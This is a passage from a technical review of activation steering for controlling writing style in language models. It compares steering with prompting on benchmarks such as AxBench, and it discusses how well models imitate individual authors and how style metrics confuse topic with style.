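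Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed these patterns in eleven real models, with twelve concepts that included joy, humour and impoliteness. Two features of the work limit how far its results apply to style. They measured damage by how well the steered model predicted ordinary web pages, but a more joyful model should predict those pages less well, so some of the measured damage is the intended change. The theory also treats a concept as a set of words. Under extreme steering towards impoliteness, the most likely words included "rude", "disrespectful" and "insulting", which are mostly words for describing an impolite text rather than for writing one. A style that consists of sentence rhythm has no such set of words, so it may respond differently to steering strength.

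It is also hard to predict which vectors will work. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the distance between the positive and negative activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a strong relationship using a different measure, the squared distance divided by the spread within each group. A large distance is of little use if the spread is so wide that the groups still overlap.

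Some researchers try to limit the damage by steering for less time. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with an SAE feature at constant strength could make a model repeat a single word, such as "Since", when solving maths problems. Xie reduced the strength at each step t, counting from 0:

λₜ = λ / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With ω = 1 and k = 3, the second token gets an eighth of the original strength and the fourth gets a sixty-fourth. Reducing the strength this way made the model less repetitive and still led it to reason step by step.

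A style may persist after steering stops because each new token depends on the text so far. A letter that opens formally, for example, is likely to continue formally. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that brief steering, sometimes of a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole text and did less harm to the model's general abilities. To test this for style, researchers could steer only the first sentence of a long text and have readers rate the style of the last one.

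### Is it easier just to ask?

A user can also get a formal letter by asking the model for one, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison between steering and asking. It sampled 500 concept descriptions from the published labels of SAE features for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 72 examples that expressed it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. Each steering method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten unrelated instructions. *AxBench* used five of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to score the result.

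A judging model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into gibberish.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods could detect each concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

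| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained add-on | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting easily outperformed the steering methods, and its lead was larger on the larger model. SAE features did worse than the simple difference of averages, which was the best detector but steered poorly. With every steering method, increasing the strength lowered scores for following the instruction.

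People often cite this result against steering in general, but it is weaker evidence about style. The concepts came from SAE labels, which tend to describe particular words or topics, and the paper's own illustration is the Golden Gate Bridge. Describing how one particular person writes is much harder than asking for a mention of a bridge, so a vector made from examples might have an advantage for style.

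Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because the features were poorly labelled. They made new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" and mostly inactive in the others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several of the sites, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, although prompting still did better.

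SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the presence of the concept, so almost all of the remaining gap was in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". They chose a separate strength for each feature and present this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing a separate strength for each concept, so the better labels are more likely to explain the improvement. Selecting only popular tags with a well-matched feature also helped. Stack Exchange posts aren't tagged with styles such as "wistful", so this method would need a different source of labels for style.

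Xie's comparison of SAE features with differences of averages had mixed results. SAE features did better on mathematical reasoning. For making Gemma 2 9B write in JSON, a data format, the difference of averages succeeded 97.6% of the time and the best single SAE feature 43.9%. The test closest to style was writing entirely in lower case:

| Method | Answers entirely in lower case |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 0% |
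| Direct instruction | 80.0% |
| Best SAE feature | 92.2% |
| Difference of averages | 95.6% |

Steering worked better than prompting at getting the model to write in lower case. Xie notes that the SAE features that worked seemed unrelated to lower case, judging by their labels. A constant vector suits this style better than most because a rule about capital letters applies equally at every token.

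Steering does worse when the request has several parts. *Steer Like the LLM*, which adjusts the steering strength for each token, compared well with prompting on AxBench and at giving the model a persona. Prompting still worked better for complicated instructions, which a single direction could not represent. An instruction such as "be formal, but open with a joke" would presumably be difficult for the same reason.

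### Can prompted models imitate ordinary writers?

Prompting may be much easier to beat at imitating an individual's style than at controlling topics, where it is a strong baseline. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate 400 people who were not famous writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. A verification model then judged whether the result and the real text had the same author. The table gives the range across models for the share of results judged to have the same author as the real text.

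| Type of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The samples contributed little to the high pass rates for news. The models passed 93% of the time without seeing any of the journalist's writing (first column), because the two texts share their content by design and news has a house style. On blogs, where people write more individually, about four in five imitations failed even with samples. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

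In a second test, a classifier predicted the author of each text, and the result counted as a success if the right author was among its top five guesses. For news, the success rate for models given no samples was 84% to 88%, compared with 10% for random guessing among 50 journalists. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to topic, since each journalist covers particular subjects.

Later studies also found that individual style is difficult to imitate. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o, given genuine samples of an author's writing, did not consistently pass as that author. In *PersonalBench*, which covers 50 authors, a score for whether two generated texts imitated the same person had an AUC of 0.918. The AUC was only 0.632 when the score was used to match generated texts with the person's real writing.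 The models evidently produced a recognisable style for each author, but it was mostly not the author's own.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may imitate authors better, but *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that each model it tested kept its own characteristic style while imitating authors. It also notes that a text that fails a verification test might still fool a human reader.

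None of these studies included steering. In tests that compared steering with prompting on a writer's style, steering did about as well as examples in the prompt for translators' styles, and A3S copied its exemplar far less than a prompted model did. It would be useful to run Wang and colleagues' tests on steered texts, especially blogs, where prompting leaves much room for improvement.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

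All of these comparisons depend on automatic scores, which can be high even when the text is bad. The translation experiment showed that a classifier may label incoherent text as human at extreme steering strengths. Diallo and colleagues' emotion classifier was most confident at λ = 0.35, the strength at which readers found the text hardest to follow. If strong steering fills an answer with words such as "happiness" and "joyful", a classifier is likely to label it joyful even if it is hard to follow.

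Copying can also produce a high score, as it did for the prompted imitations in Tran and colleagues' tests. In one variation, Wang and colleagues gave the models the opening of the real text to continue. This made the results more likely to pass as human writing for all four types of text. Direct copying of the opening can't explain the gain, because they scored only the continuation.

Length affects the scores too, and not always in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues chose samples that were about as long as the Reddit post the model had to write, the results changed as follows:

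| Measure, for Reddit posts | Random samples | Samples of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Passed verification | 68.1% | 70.1% |
| Matched the author's style profile | 71.8% | 56.6% |
| Passed as human writing | 10.9% | 51.5% |

The imitation appears to have improved enormously in the last row but to have become much worse in the middle row. Steering can also change the length of the text as a side effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that a model's ordinary answers were much longer than its steered ones, so it compared the effects on activations over only the first 50 tokens.

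The correlations between the main measures in *PersonalBench* were all below 0.07 in absolute value, so an output's score on one measure was almost no help in predicting its scores on the others. This suggests that the measures don't all capture style, since scores that did would tend to agree. A paper that reports only one measure might therefore have reached a different conclusion with another.

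Scores that work on human writing may also fail on text from language models. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested how well various measures distinguish between styles. On texts from language models, style embeddings performed 38.3% worse than in another of the paper's settings, measures based on shared word sequences 26.7% worse, and language models acting as judges 11.3% worse. This is a particular worry for steering experiments, because all their outputs come from language models and many of their scores come from style embeddings.

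Human judgments are not fully reliable either, and the same study found that people agree less about style than about content. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the average of ten readers, it was between 0.71 and 0.87. A researcher will therefore learn little by asking only two colleagues to look over some outputs.

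Content scores have the opposite fault. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that they also react to changes in style. A successful rewrite may then lose points for changing the style, while one that barely changes the source gets full marks. For example, if the source is "The train was late and I missed the meeting", a word-overlap score will rate "The train was late and I missed the wedding" above "Owing to the late arrival of the train, I was unable to attend the meeting", although only the second rewrite reports the same facts.

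### How much of a style score is topic?

The most serious doubt about style scorers is that they may be reading the topic. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different ways. They trained classifiers to tell two translations apart, and varied how many passages the translations had in common in the training data. Their measure of overlap is

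overlap = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, which is 1 bit when there are two equally common translations. I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the data has 100 passages from each translation, 40 of which appear in both. Knowing that a text is one of those 40 passages doesn't help identify its translation, but the other 60 from each translation appear only in that translation, so knowing the passage identifies the translation. I(C; S) is then 0.6 bits and the overlap is 0.4.

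| Overlap in training | Accuracy with the same overlap | Accuracy when content gives nothing away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored highest on an ordinary test did little better than guessing when it couldn't rely on content. The one that scored lowest was the most dependable, scoring between about 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. Liu and colleagues also tried to use each classifier's internal representation to identify the passage it had been given. They succeeded more than 70% of the time with no overlap in training, and less than 10% with full overlap.

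The experiment used one type of classifier and one book, and differences between translations may be easier or harder to learn than differences between formal and casual prose. But the method would work for any style with parallel texts, such as formality, which has plenty of them. Different authors rarely write the same thing, so a classifier for authors will usually have an overlap close to zero.

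The classifier that Popp and colleagues used for scientific abstracts, for example, identified the right author 31.0% of the time from content alone. When they kept the style instructions and changed the content, accuracy fell to chance or below for every model. They point out that either the classifier can't recognise an author on an unfamiliar topic or the models can't carry an author's style over to one.

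The training data for style embeddings is designed to avoid the problem. Patel and colleagues trained StyleDistance on sets of three texts. The first two share a style, such as the active voice, but differ in content. The third paraphrases one of them in a contrasting style, such as the passive voice. Training moves the first text's embedding closer to the second's than to the third's. In half of the sets, the third text paraphrases the first, so an embedding that relied on content would wrongly place those two closer together.

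They tested whether this had worked by comparing a given sentence with two others, one with the same style but different content and one with the same content but a different style. The embedding is right if it places the given sentence closer to the one with the same style. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Embedding | Formality | Contractions | Average over five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
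| LUAR | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' embedding | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, artificial examples only | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The new training helps, but even the best embedding chose the sentence with matching content more than two-thirds of the time. Formality is the exception, so formality scores are more trustworthy than the rest. LUAR, which many authorship studies use, chose the matching content almost every time.

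The test is deliberately harsh because paraphrases share all their content, which real texts seldom do. The results matter most when a steering vector may encode an author's favourite subjects. If a vector makes a model write about dogs, and the target author often writes about dogs, a scorer like LUAR could treat the shared topic as a similarity in style.

### What a convincing test of style transfer must report

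A test of style transfer should rewrite source texts on topics that played no part in making the vector, and report the following:

- **Joint success.** The share of rewrites that have the right style, keep the facts and read well. If half the rewrites get only the style right and the other half keep only the facts, both averages are 50% and not one rewrite has succeeded.
- **Every strength tested.** Scores for style, content and fluency at each value of λ, with the final value chosen on separate texts.
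- **The alternatives.** Results for the unsteered model, a plain instruction, examples in the prompt, and a random vector of the same length. For an author's style, also the results with another author's vector.
- **The range of the style score.** What the scorer gives to the unchanged source text, to a neutral rewrite, and to the target author's real writing on other subjects.
- **The scorer's dependence on topic.** Its accuracy on texts where the content gives no clue to the style.
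- **Length and copying.** The length of each output compared with the source, and how much of its wording comes from the exemplar.
- **A check of the facts.** A list of the source's claims that the rewrite has kept, lost, altered or added, since a single similarity score can miss the change from "meeting" to "wedding".
- **Readers' judgements.** Several readers for each text, separate questions about style, meaning and fluency, the exact wording of the questions, and how far the readers agreed.
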